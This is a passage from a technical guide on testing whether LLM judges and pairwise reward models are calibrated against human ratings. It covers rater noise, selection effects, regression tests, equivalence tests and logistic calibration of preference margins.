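Rater 2's errors are unrelated to the grader's scores, so the numerator equals the covariance between scores and true quality. The two raters' errors are unrelated to each other, so the denominator equals the variance of true quality. Neither rater's error variance appears in either term. For the perfect grader, both covariances are 1, so the slope is 1.

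Rater 2 can even use the scale differently. If rater 2's ratings move only half a point for each point of true quality, both covariances halve and the slope stays the same. Rater 1 does need to use the scale properly, because rater 1's ratings set the units of the slope. When both raters use the scale properly, a developer can swap their roles and average the two results.

Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, warn against using this method on standardized measurements. Researchers often convert each rater's ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make strict and lenient raters comparable. This conversion already shrinks a noisy rater's scale, so the instrument corrects too much. With standardized ratings, the perfect grader in the example would have an uncorrected response slope of 0.78 and a "corrected" one of 1.28. Dividing 0.78 by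 the square root of the correlation between the raters gives the correct slope of 1. Leaving the ratings in their original units is simpler. Subtracting each rater's mean is harmless if every rater saw a random selection of outputs.

Using another language model as the second rater would save money. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) did this in a study of wages, using occupation scores from two models, Haiku and Sonnet. Using one model's scores as an instrument for the other's raised the slope from 0.080 to 0.100. Dividing the original slope by the estimated reliability of 0.88 would have raised it only to 0.091.

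The method requires independent errors, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine LLM judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A model that replaces rater 2 may well share errors with the grader too, which would inflate the numerator of the formula and make the grader look more responsive to quality than it is.

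### False compression from sorting by rating

Many people check a grader by sorting outputs into bands by human rating, which is the grouping Tichy warned against for sales forecasts. If the grader's average score is below the average rating in the high bands and above it in the low ones, they conclude that its scores are compressed.

The perfect grader fails this check. With normally distributed quality and errors, the top fifth of outputs by one rater's ratings averages 1.79 points above the mean. Some of those outputs are there because the rater happened to be generous, so the group's true quality averages only 1.09 points above the mean. The perfect grader's scores match true quality, so they appear to be 0.70 points too low for the best work. In the bottom fifth, they appear to be 0.70 points too high.

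This is regression to the mean, and Fontanari and Santos show that it is mathematically the same effect as attenuation. They recount how Horace Secrist, in 1933, mistook temporary fluctuations in business results for evidence that firms were converging on mediocrity. The statistician Harold Hotelling later pointed out the error.

Sorting outputs by one rater's ratings and measuring against another's fixes this. The random errors that helped put an output in rater 1's top band don't affect rater 2, whose ratings of that band also average 1.09 above the mean. The perfect grader's scores now match the human ratings in every band. Sunkavalli used this check on school essays with two raters each, and compared the raters with each other in the same way to see how much compression rater error alone would produce. The judges' scores still looked compressed on two of the four sets of essays.

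The split-rater check removes the part of the pattern that comes from rater error, but leaves the shrinkage that Lee and Chen derived for the best linear predictions. For outputs in rater 1's top band, a calibrated grader that accounts for half the variance in true quality would give scores averaging about 0.55 above the mean, while rater 2's scores would average 1.09 above it. This grader responds weakly to quality but has no excess compression. Sorting by the grader's score instead reveals excess compression, and it needs only one rater per output because errors in the ratings then average out within each band.

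### When the corrections fail

Averaging, dividing by reliability and using a second rater as an instrument all require the raters' errors to be independent of one another and of the grader's errors. Raters who share a bias break the first condition. Suppose a developer hires two raters from the same agency, whose training taught both to favor long answers more than the intended users do. Let 0.24 of each rater's error variance of 0.64 come from this shared preference. The covariance between the raters is then 1.24 instead of 1, and using the second rater as an instrument gives the perfect grader a slope of 0.81 instead of 1. Dividing by the reliability gives the same wrong answer, because the raters' agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. Averaging the ratings of a hundred raters from that agency wouldn't raise the slope above 0.81 either.

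If the grader also favors long answers to the same degree, the noise-corrected slope returns to one, and the calibration slope is also one. The grader predicts these raters correctly, so only raters without the preference could expose the problem. In a similar case from medicine, the Intersalt study corrected the relation between salt and blood pressure for day-to-day variation in salt excretion, and critics questioned whether the errors in the two measurements were unrelated, as Berglund recounts.

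People can also disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes rating tasks where more than one answer is correct, for example because a comment is offensive in one culture but not in another. It distinguishes between such differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making raters pick one option when they find two reasonable.

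Disagreement among raters doesn't necessarily bias the slope. If half of the group would rate an output 3 and the other half 5, its true quality as defined here is 4. When raters are drawn at random, their disagreement acts as error around that average, and the corrections work as usual. The corrections go wrong when raters aren't drawn at random. If the same two raters, one from each half, rate the whole sample, the covariance between their ratings reflects only what the two halves have in common, and may leave out much of what the group's average rating depends on.

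The average may also be the wrong target, since nobody in this example would give the output a 4. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) instead compares judges with the whole distribution of human ratings for each item. A calibration slope can't show whether a grader detects that people disagree about an output. Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters an option for every position they might hold, such as "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with these options worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without them.

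Showing raters the grader's score causes a worse problem, because it distorts the calibration slope too. If each rater gave the displayed score 30 percent of the weight and their own opinion 70 percent, a compressed grader with a calibration slope of 2 would appear to have a slope of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.7, and its offset would look 30 percent smaller. The raters would also agree with one another more, which would raise their apparent reliability. The developer can't recover the original opinions without knowing the weight, so the scores have to stay hidden until the ratings are in.

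### Choosing which outputs people rate

Random sampling does not bias the slope of either regression, but developers often have reasons to sample differently. They may want equal numbers of good and bad outputs, or may already have ratings only for outputs that a grader flagged. The effect on each slope depends on which variable determined the selection.

Grader C from the previous section was calibrated and had a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings. The table shows its slopes when the sample doubles or halves the variance of one variable, assuming straight-line relationships with even scatter.

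| How the developer chose the outputs | Calibration slope | Response slope |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| By human rating, doubling its variance | 1.47 | 0.36 |
| By human rating, halving its variance | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| By grader score, doubling its variance | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| By grader score, halving its variance | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Selecting outputs by the right-hand variable doesn't change the slope, because it affects how many points lie at each position along the line but not their average height there. If outputs are selected by the left-hand variable, points are kept or dropped because of their height, which moves those averages and can change the slope. A developer who collects equal numbers of outputs at each human rating to balance a test could therefore find excess compression in a calibrated grader. One who looks only at outputs that people liked could conclude that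 the same grader's scores are too spread out. Sunkavalli's essay sample was stratified by human mark, so a calibration slope from it might not match the slope in the full collection.

The same rule applies when choosing outputs for a second rating. Berglund reports that re-measuring the 20 to 30 percent of cases with the most extreme first measurements often gives nearly as precise a correction as re-measuring all of them. When outputs are selected this way, by their first rating, the slope of the second rating on the first still estimates reliability correctly. An intraclass correlation computed from those outputs would be too high, because the selection exaggerates the differences between them.

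To estimate the calibration slope from a sample that isn't purely random, a developer should select outputs by score, for example by dividing them into score bands and drawing at random within each. If the true relationship between scores and human ratings is curved, the fitted line depends on how many outputs come from each band. Weighting each band by its share of the full pool recovers the line that a random sample would have given.

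In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design for estimating a model's accuracy, with bands based on the model's stated confidence. The weighted estimates were nearly unbiased even though the confidence levels were badly calibrated. With 200 checked answers, drawing equally from every band gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while drawing in proportion to band size gave 2.46. Drawing equally from score bands can still make sense here, because the goal is to estimate a slope rather than an average, and a slope estimate benefits from extra outputs at the ends of the range.

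A narrow range of quality worsens both regressions. When a strong model writes all the outputs, the standard deviation of true quality might be 0.5 instead of 1. With the same rater, the reliability then falls from 0.61 to 0.28, and so does the perfect grader's response slope. Averaging four such raters would bring both back to 0.61. The calibration slope is still one on average, but its standard error doubles, so the developer needs four times as many outputs for the same precision. Adding outputs from weaker models widens the range, but the results then describe a pool of outputs that the grader may never score in use.

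The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings among outputs also depends on the regression. With 400 ratings and the calibrated grader that accounts for half the variance in true quality, one rating for each of 400 outputs gives the calibration slope a standard error of about 0.08, while four ratings for each of 100 outputs give 0.11. Rating more outputs works better here because it also averages out the grader's errors, whereas adding raters per output reduces only the rater error. Judging individual outputs calls for more ratings of each one. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, allow-or-suppress decisions based on a single rating differed from the whole population's decision for 30 percent of items. A developer who needs only the two slopes can have people rate most outputs once and have a second person rate about a hundred randomly chosen outputs.

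## Estimating the slope and intercept and testing them

Once people have rated the sample, a developer has a score and a human rating for each output. Testing the grader then takes five steps:

1. Plot human ratings against grader scores, with the 45-degree line and a smoothed curve through the points.
2. Subtract each score from its human rating, and regress the difference on the centered score (the score minus the mean score).
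3. Test the offset, the calibration slope, and both together.
4. Check whether a curve fits better than a straight line.
5. Repeat the regression within subgroups, such as types of task.

### Fitting the line and testing it

The plot comes first because the slope and intercept can't show every problem. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020) recommend the smoothed curve because predictions can be systematically too high or too low even when the calibration slope is one.

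The regression in step 2 is

human rating − score = m + c × (score − mean score) + error

The constant m is the offset with its sign reversed, and c is the calibration slope minus one. Both are zero for a calibrated grader. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) points out that testing whether both coefficients are zero in a regression of forecast errors on forecasts is the same as testing for an intercept of zero and a slope of one in a regression of outcomes on forecasts. Centering the score doesn't change c, but it makes the constant a direct estimate of the offset.

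The score has to be on the right-hand side here too. Regressing the same difference on the human rating instead gives one minus the response slope, which is 0.64 for grader C and would look like severe compression even though C is calibrated.

Grader A had an offset of +0.4 and a calibration slope of 1.2. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the human ratings scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error (SE), which measures how much an estimate varies between random samples, is 0.8 / √n for m and 0.8 / (0.5 × √n) for c, where n is the number of outputs. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives its t-value, and values beyond about ±1.96 count as significant at the 5 percent level. If the estimates come out exactly at their true values, the results are:

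| | Estimate | SE, 400 outputs | t | SE, 100 outputs | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant m | −0.40 | 0.04 | −10.0 | 0.08 | −5.0 |
| Slope c (b − 1) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| Joint statistic | | | 106 | | 27 |

The joint statistic tests whether m and c are both zero. With a centered score the two estimates are uncorrelated, so the statistic is simply the sum of the squared t-values, here 100 + 6.25 for 400 outputs. It has two degrees of freedom, one for each coefficient, and a calibrated grader would exceed 5.99 in only 5 percent of samples. (These formulas assume that human ratings scatter equally at every score. They often scatter less near the ends of a scale, so it is safer to use the robust standard errors that most statistics packages offer.)

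Mincer and Zarnowitz recommended running the joint test first and testing the offset and slope separately only if it rejects. Someone looking for compression should test the slope whether or not the joint test rejects. Nearly all of grader A's joint statistic of 106 comes from the offset, and with 100 outputs the joint test still rejects decisively while the slope test doesn't reject. Conversely, a grader with no offset and a slope t-value of 2.2 has a joint statistic of 4.84, so it passes the joint test but fails the slope test.

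### What each fault adds to the error

A t-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the fault. Mincer and Zarnowitz's three-part split of the mean squared error measures how much each fault adds to the error. For grader A, the offset contributes 0.4² = 0.16, the slope 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01 and noise 0.64, for a total of 0.81. The offset accounts for 20 percent of the squared error and the slope for 1 percent. The slope's share can be much larger. In one set of ten annual forecasts of business spending on plant and equipment that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined, the calibration slope was 0.605. It accounted for 44 percent of the squared error, and the bias in the mean for 4 percent.

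*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) groups the parts differently. Miscalibration is the error that a straight-line correction would remove, which is 0.17 for grader A. Uncertainty is the error from giving every output the average rating, here 1. Discrimination is how much lower the error is with the corrected scores than with the average rating, here 0.36. The mean squared error is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.17 − 0.36 + 1 = 0.81.

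A better predictor can fail the joint test while a worse one passes. Dimitriadis and Puke compared forecasts of how much a stock index future would fluctuate each day between 2008 and 2022. On an error measure suited to such forecasts, a model that used trading data from within each day averaged 1.78 and a simpler model averaged 2.52. The test rejected calibration for the more accurate model (p = 0.001) but not for the simpler one (p = 0.991). The more accurate model's miscalibration was only 0.03, much smaller than its 0.78 advantage in discrimination.

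A developer who discards every grader that fails the joint test could therefore discard the best one, even though a straight-line correction would have fixed its calibration.

### Why the raw intercept misleads

Many studies regress human ratings on uncentered scores and report the intercept. Grader A's intercept is −1.08, though its scores are only 0.4 too high on average. The intercept is the predicted human rating at a score of zero, which is off the scale. It is also imprecise, because estimating it requires extending the line far beyond the data. With 400 outputs, its standard error is 0.27, compared with 0.04 for the offset.

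Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that an intercept of zero and a slope of one are sufficient for unbiased forecasts but not necessary. Unbiased here means only that the forecasts are right on average, or that the offset is zero. Because the fitted line passes through the two means, this happens whenever

intercept = (1 − b) × mean score

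An intercept of zero and a slope of one satisfy this equation, but so do many other pairs. For example, Grader B has an intercept of 1.2, a slope of 0.6 and a mean score of 3. It has no offset, because (1 − 0.6) × 3 = 1.2, but its scores are still too spread out. To test for an offset alone, a developer can test whether the average difference between human ratings and scores is zero by regressing the difference on a constant. Archer and colleagues call this average "calibration-in-the-large".

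Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, ran both tests on 26 inflation forecasts made about a year ahead. The intercept was 1.56 and the slope 0.42, and the joint test rejected calibration. But actual inflation averaged only 0.13 percentage points above the forecasts, which was not significant (p = 0.76). The average forecast was 2.46 percent, so a slope of 0.42 would produce an intercept of 1.43 even with no average error, and only the remaining 0.13 is bias.

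The same confusion appears in work on graders. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) regresses human ratings on judge scores and interprets a positive intercept as the judge rating too low and a slope far below one as its scores being compressed toward the middle. By that interpretation, grader B would be a harsh judge with compressed scores, but its average is right and its scores are too spread out. The mistake affects the diagnosis but not the corrected scores, because the fitted line that produces them is the same however its coefficients are interpreted.

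### How many outputs the slope test needs

Grader A's slope is wrong by 0.2, but with 100 outputs the slope test would detect this only about 24 percent of the time. With 400 outputs it would do so about 71 percent of the time. The number needed for an 80 percent chance, at the 5 percent significance level, is

n = 7.85 × (residual SD / SD of scores)² / (slope error)²

For grader A, detecting a slope error of 0.2 would take 7.85 × 1.6² / 0.2², or about 500 outputs, and detecting an error of 0.1 would take about 2,000. Compression also makes itself harder to detect, because the slope estimate is less precise when scores are narrowly spread.

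A developer can also plan for a confidence interval of a chosen width. Archer and colleagues derive the standard error of the calibration slope from the slope and the correlation alone:

SE² = b² × (1 − r²) / ((n − 1) × r²)

One recommendation is a 95 percent confidence interval for the slope no wider than 0.2, such as 0.9 to 1.1. A calibrated grader would need 685 outputs for this if its correlation with human ratings is 0.6, and 218 if it is 0.8. Estimating the offset, or average error, usually takes fewer. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* by Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts pain on a scale from 0 to 100. In its calculation, 184 patients would be enough to estimate the average error to within 2.5 points either way, but estimating the slope to within 0.15 would take 258.

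Smoothed curves need even more data than slopes. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid will deteriorate. At a predicted risk of 90 percent, the curves' estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 60 to 100 percent. Human ratings on a scale carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome, but a bend in a curve drawn through 100 outputs may still be due to chance.

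### When a grader errs on the safe side

The tests assume that a grader should report the average human rating, but developers sometimes want something else. For example, a developer might prompt an LLM judge to give the lower mark when in doubt, because passing bad work does more harm than failing good work. A judge that follows this instruction perfectly will have a negative offset and fail the joint test.

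Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out the effect for forecasters who minimize squared errors but give errors in one direction more weight. Let *a* be the weight on errors from predicting too low and 1 − *a* the weight on errors from predicting too high. For a forecaster who uses all available information, the regression gives

m = (1 − 2a) × average absolute error

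c = (1 − 2a) × Cov(score, absolute error) / Var(score)

With equal weights, *a* is 0.5 and both coefficients are zero. Suppose instead that a grader is instructed to treat scoring too high as three times as bad as scoring too low, so *a* is 0.25. Its scores will then be too low by half its average absolute error. The slope stays at one if errors are equally large at every score. But if the average absolute error grows by 0.2 for each extra point of score, c is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the calibration slope is 1.1, so the grader looks slightly compressed even though it used its information exactly as instructed.

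Elliott and colleagues applied this to 108 professional forecasters of American economic growth. The standard test rejected unbiasedness for 29 of them at the 5 percent level. When the test allowed unequal weights, most versions rejected for about 5 percent of forecasters, the share expected by chance. The required asymmetry was modest, with most estimates of *a* between 0.3 and 0.5. Elliott and colleagues caution that such tests are weak when each forecaster has only a few dozen forecasts. Asymmetric weights can also hide a forecaster's poor use of information, which may cancel the bias that the weights produce.

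To check whether unequal weights could explain a grader's slope, a developer can regress the absolute errors on the score, as Elliott and colleagues suggest. If the absolute errors don't change with the score, unequal weights can explain an offset but not a slope different from one. If unequal weights do explain the slope, the grader is cautious on purpose rather than misjudging the size of differences. The fitted line shows what human rating to expect at each score in either case.

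### Several outputs for each prompt

Evaluations often include several answers to the same prompt. If a grader misjudges what a prompt asks for, it will probably misjudge all the answers in the same direction, so four answers to one prompt carry less information than one answer to each of four prompts. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this, so they are too small.

Suppose grader A's 400 outputs are four answers to each of 100 prompts. If errors correlate at 0.4 and scores at 0.6 between answers to the same prompt, the variance of the slope estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.72. Its standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.105, and its t-value falls from 2.5 to 1.9, which is no longer significant. The standard error of the offset rises more, from 0.04 to 0.059, because its variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2.

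A gap between the ordinary standard errors and those clustered by prompt is a sign that errors are correlated within prompts. A developer can also resample whole prompts with replacement many times, re-estimating the slope each time to see how much it varies. If each rater judged many outputs, errors may also be correlated within raters.

Grouped outputs also raise the question of whether the developer needs the slope across all prompts or the slope among answers to the same prompt. A grader might correctly give higher scores to answers to simple requests, which are usually good, yet be poor at comparing two answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this pattern in 5,000 prompts with four answers each. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but 0.27 among answers to the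 same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. This was partly because the judge gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs.

Landesberg measured correlations, but slopes can differ in the same way. The within-prompt slope comes from regressing each human rating's distance from its prompt's average on the score's distance from its own prompt average. The between-prompt slope comes from regressing the prompts' average ratings on their average scores. The ordinary calibration slope is a weighted average of the two:

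b = w × between-prompt slope + (1 − w) × within-prompt slope

Here w is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. If w is 0.5, the between-prompt slope is 1.4 and the within-prompt slope is 0.6, the overall slope is one. The grader then passes the slope test, even though it understates differences between prompts and exaggerates differences between answers to the same prompt. A regression on both the prompt's average score and each answer's deviation from that average estimates the two slopes together. The within-prompt slope matters for comparing answers to the same prompt, and the between-prompt slope matters for comparing easy tasks with hard ones.

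### Limited scales and curved relationships

Most rating scales are bounded, and many allow only whole numbers. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had four language models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the scores of two Qwen models clustered near 10. On the diagram, such scores form a tall column of points at the right-hand edge. The slope then depends largely on the few outputs with low scores, and can change a lot if a handful of them are removed.

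The human scale also has a ceiling, at 10. The line for the compressed grader with five outputs was 2 × score − 6, which reaches 10 at a score of 8 and predicts an impossible human rating of 12 at a score of 9. The true relationship therefore has to flatten above a score of 8. A straight line fitted to a large sample from this grader would be too shallow in the middle of the scale and too steep at the top.

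Diebold and Lopez suggest testing for curvature by adding powers of the forecast to the regression. For a grader, adding the square of the centered score is usually enough. A negative coefficient means that the curve flattens toward the top, so a given difference between high scores reflects a smaller difference in quality than the overall slope implies. With a whole-number scale, a simpler check is to compare the average human rating at each score, with its confidence interval, to the fitted line. Curvature at the top matters most to a developer who uses the grader to choose among good outputs.

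Rounding can also change the slope. If grader A gave decimal scores and a developer rounded them to whole numbers, the variance of the scores would rise by about 0.08, while their covariance with human ratings would stay about the same. The calibration slope would drop from 1.2 to about 0.9, so the rounded scores would be slightly too spread out.

Averaging several runs of a judge raises the slope instead. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 runs per solution in some of its comparisons, which removes most of the random variation between runs. If that variation made up a quarter of the variance of a calibrated judge's scores, averaging it away would raise the slope from 1 to about 1.33. A slope therefore applies only to scores produced in the same way as those in the test.

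### Subgroups with different slopes

A grader might have a slope of 1.4 on computer code and 0.6 on essays. If its scores have the same mean and spread on both, and the average human rating is also the same, a sample with equal numbers of each gives an overall slope of one. The points on the plot follow two crossing lines, which may be visible already but are much easier to see if the points are colored by type of task.

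Differences in offset between groups can also hide a wrong slope. Seong and Lee divided the Bank of Korea's forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the bank's target when each forecast was made. For 36 forecasts made one quarter ahead, the overall slope was 1.00 and the joint test didn't reject calibration. The slopes within the two groups were 0.76 and 0.79, and the joint test rejected calibration in both. The bank tended to forecast too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. This moved the two groups of points apart vertically and made the line through all of them steeper than the line through either group. The groups contained only 13 and 23 forecasts, so their exact slopes are uncertain.

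To test for such differences, a developer can add an indicator for each subgroup to the regression, and the product of each indicator and the centered score. The coefficients on the products show how much the slopes differ. If a developer splits a sample into two equal halves, the difference between their slopes has twice the standard error of the overall slope, so detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many outputs as detecting a change of that size in the overall slope. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 tests at the 5 percent level, which is a reason to choose the subgroups before looking at the results.

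Subgroups must be based on variables known without the human ratings, such as task type or answer length, because selecting outputs by human rating changes the calibration slope.

### Showing that a grader is calibrated

Failing to reject calibration doesn't show that a grader is calibrated. Grader A passes the slope test with 100 outputs because the sample is too small to detect its error, so a developer could get a good result by collecting fewer ratings. Conversely, with 10,000 outputs, a grader with a correlation of 0.6 and a slope of 1.04 would fail, though hardly anyone would notice the error in practice.

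*A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (Robinson, Duursma and Marshall, 2005) reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that predictions and observations differ. The developer can conclude that they are similar only if the data provide enough evidence. The developer first chooses how large an error is acceptable, for example by allowing a calibration slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The grader passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the slope lies inside that range. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out slopes below 0.8 and the other slopes above 1.2.

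The table applies both tests to graders with a correlation of 0.6, assuming that each estimate comes out exactly at the true slope.

| True slope | Outputs | 90 percent interval | Ordinary slope test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 0.78 to 1.22 | Not rejected | Not shown |
| 1.00 | 400 | 0.89 to 1.11 | Not rejected | Similar to one |
| 1.20 | 100 | 0.94 to 1.46 | Not rejected | Not shown |
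| 1.20 | 400 | 1.07 to 1.33 | Rejected | Not shown |
| 1.04 | 10,000 | 1.02 to 1.06 | Rejected | Similar to one |

With 100 outputs, neither test can distinguish a calibrated grader from grader A, so the sample is too small. A calibrated grader needs about 380 outputs for an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test with this range, and about 1,500 if the range is 0.9 to 1.1.

The offset needs its own acceptable range, in rating points. The software described in *Package {equivalence}* (Robinson, 2025) allows 25 percent either way by default for both the intercept and the slope. An early version of the code, *R/equiv.boot.lm.R* (2005), centers the predictions and compares the intercept with the mean prediction, which avoids relying on a zero that lies off the scale. The default is generous for a grader with a mean score of 3.4 on a five-point scale, since it would allow an offset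 of 0.85 points. The range should depend on how large an error would have to be to change a decision.

A grader that passes the tests for both offset and slope can still give the wrong pass rate. If human ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, people give 16 percent of outputs a 4 or more. The calibrated grader C, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, gives a 4 or more to only 5 percent. Lyu and Thompson found the same problem after fitting straight-line corrections to their judges' scores. The corrections removed almost all the error in mean ratings, but the share of responses scoring at least 7 was still wrong by a median of 11.6 percentage points, and by 39.6 points for the worst judge.

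## Testing reward models trained on pairwise preferences

A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which of two answers people will choose, so a developer can't match its scores to human ratings. The test therefore regresses human choices on the margin, the difference between the two answers' scores. Human judgment is still the dependent variable, so the slope is still a calibration slope.

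### What the scores mean

The Bradley-Terry formula applies the sigmoid to the margin, so the margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. A margin of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on these margins. For each pair in the training data, the loss is

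loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A poem that scores 6 isn't necessarily better than a summary that scores 2. You can still compare two systems that answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel when you subtract one system's scores from the other's.

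Doubling every score changes the predicted preference probabilities, and the scale of the scores has meaning only through those probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by treating each answer's quality as a random quantity. The preference probability is then the chance that one answer's value exceeds the other's, and under certain assumptions about the distributions, this chance is the sigmoid of the margin between their scores. The more randomly people choose, the smaller the margin for a given difference in quality. A reward model trained on the choices of careful experts may therefore have margins too large to predict the choices of hurried crowd workers, even if both groups would rank the answers identically.

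### The logistic calibration test

The developer samples pairs of answers to the same prompt, shows each pair in random order and asks a person to choose. The margin is the score of the answer shown first minus the score of the one shown second. The regression is

log-odds of choosing the first answer = a + b × margin

A calibrated reward model has slope b = 1 and intercept a = 0. If the slope is above 1, people agree with the model more often than its margins imply, so the margins are compressed. The model is overconfident if the slope is below 1, because people agree with it less often than its margins imply.

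The intercept, a, measures an order effect. If a is 0.2, people choose the answer shown first 55 percent of the time when the two scores are equal. The intercept has this meaning only if the developer enters the answers in the order people saw them. If the developer always enters the preferred answer first, every row has the same outcome and there is nothing to estimate. The developer can enter the higher-scoring answer first when estimating the slope, as long as the intercept is fixed at zero.

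Suppose a developer tests 400 pairs, all with a margin of 2 in one direction or the other. The model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 88 percent of the time, but they do so in only 292 pairs, or 73 percent. The log-odds of 73 percent are about 1, which is half the margin, so the slope is about 0.5. Its standard error is 0.056, so the slope is almost nine standard errors below one. The model's accuracy would still be 73 percent if its margins were 20 instead of 2, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy can't detect the problem.

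Halving every score would fix these predictions. This correction, called temperature scaling, divides every margin by the constant T that best fits a separate set of human choices. When the intercept is zero, T is one divided by the slope, or 2 in this example. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures for language models that moderate content and found values from 2.7 to 9.0, or slopes of roughly 0.37 to 0.11. The scaling did not change how the models ranked items by confidence.

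A pair with nearly equal scores carries little information about the slope, because people's choices are close to a coin toss whatever the slope is. For a calibrated model, a pair with a margin of 2 carries about seven times as much information about the slope as a pair with a margin of 0.5. Beyond a margin of about 2.4 the information declines, because people almost always agree with the model. A developer can oversample the informative pairs, since selecting pairs by margin, the right-hand variable in the regression, doesn't bias the slope if the formula holds at every margin.

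The pairs still have to resemble those the model will score in use. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's probabilities can be calibrated for one distribution of comparisons and not for another. For example, a test on pairs from a weak and a strong system may reveal little about how well the model compares two answers from the same strong system.

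### What flipped choices do to the slope

Random errors in people's choices pull the rate of agreement toward 50 percent, because a mistaken choice can only replace the answer the person prefers with the other one. Random errors in human ratings cancel out of the calibration slope.

If 10 percent of choices are flipped at random, the recorded choices will agree with a correct model at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability the model predicts. The implied slope in the table is the log-odds of that rate divided by the margin.

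| Margin | Correct prediction | Agreement with 10 percent flipped | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.36 |

The model looks overconfident even though its margins are right. The implied slope also varies with the margin, so the fitted slope depends on which pairs are in the sample, and no single temperature can correct it.

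The bend helps to distinguish flipped choices from real overconfidence. For a model with a true slope of 0.71, agreement would keep rising and reach 99 percent at a margin of 6. With flipped choices it levels off at 90 percent. A developer can plot agreement against the margin and look for such a ceiling, or estimate the flip rate f along with the slope:

probability of choosing the first answer = f + (1 − 2f) × σ(b × margin)

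This needs plenty of pairs with large margins, because the ceiling is invisible at small ones.

Flipped choices in the training data have the opposite effect. If 10 percent of choices are flipped, a model that predicts them accurately gives no margin above 2.2, the log-odds of 90 percent. For pairs where careful raters' choices would justify a margin of 4, the model learns 2.05. Its slope is one when the test labels contain the same errors, but close to two on those pairs when careful raters supply the labels.

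### Disagreement as part of the target

A minority choice can be reasonable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model should reproduce variation from reasonable disagreement and ignore variation from labeling errors, but both look the same in the data.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target for a judge as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer an answer. Under this definition, if people split 73 to 27, the ideal margin is 1, regardless of how strongly each person feels. The logistic test needs only one randomly drawn rater per pair, because across many pairs the raters' choices reproduce the split.

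Testing against majority votes can make a calibrated model look severely compressed. If 73 percent of people prefer an answer, a majority of five random raters will choose it 88 percent of the time. A model with the correct margin of 1 then appears to have a slope of 1.95 instead of 1. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related point about classifiers. If annotators are evenly split, high confidence in one class isn't meaningful calibration, even when that class matches the majority vote. Developers should therefore keep each rater's choice as well as the winner of each vote.

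Asking the same people to judge some pairs again after a delay helps separate slips from differences in taste. People with fixed preferences who slip 10 percent of the time would contradict themselves on 18 percent of the repeated pairs. If different people contradict each other much more often than that, they probably have different preferences. The separation isn't perfect, since someone who finds two answers equally good will also choose inconsistently.

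A calibrated margin is zero both when everyone finds two answers equally good and when half the population strongly prefers each, so a margin of zero can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several reward functions, so that the share of functions preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who do. In the paper's experiments, such ensembles matched annotator splits better than the best possible single function that only orders answers. This kind of calibration uses only each function's ordering of the answers, not its margins, so the logistic slope doesn't test it.

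### How training changes the margins

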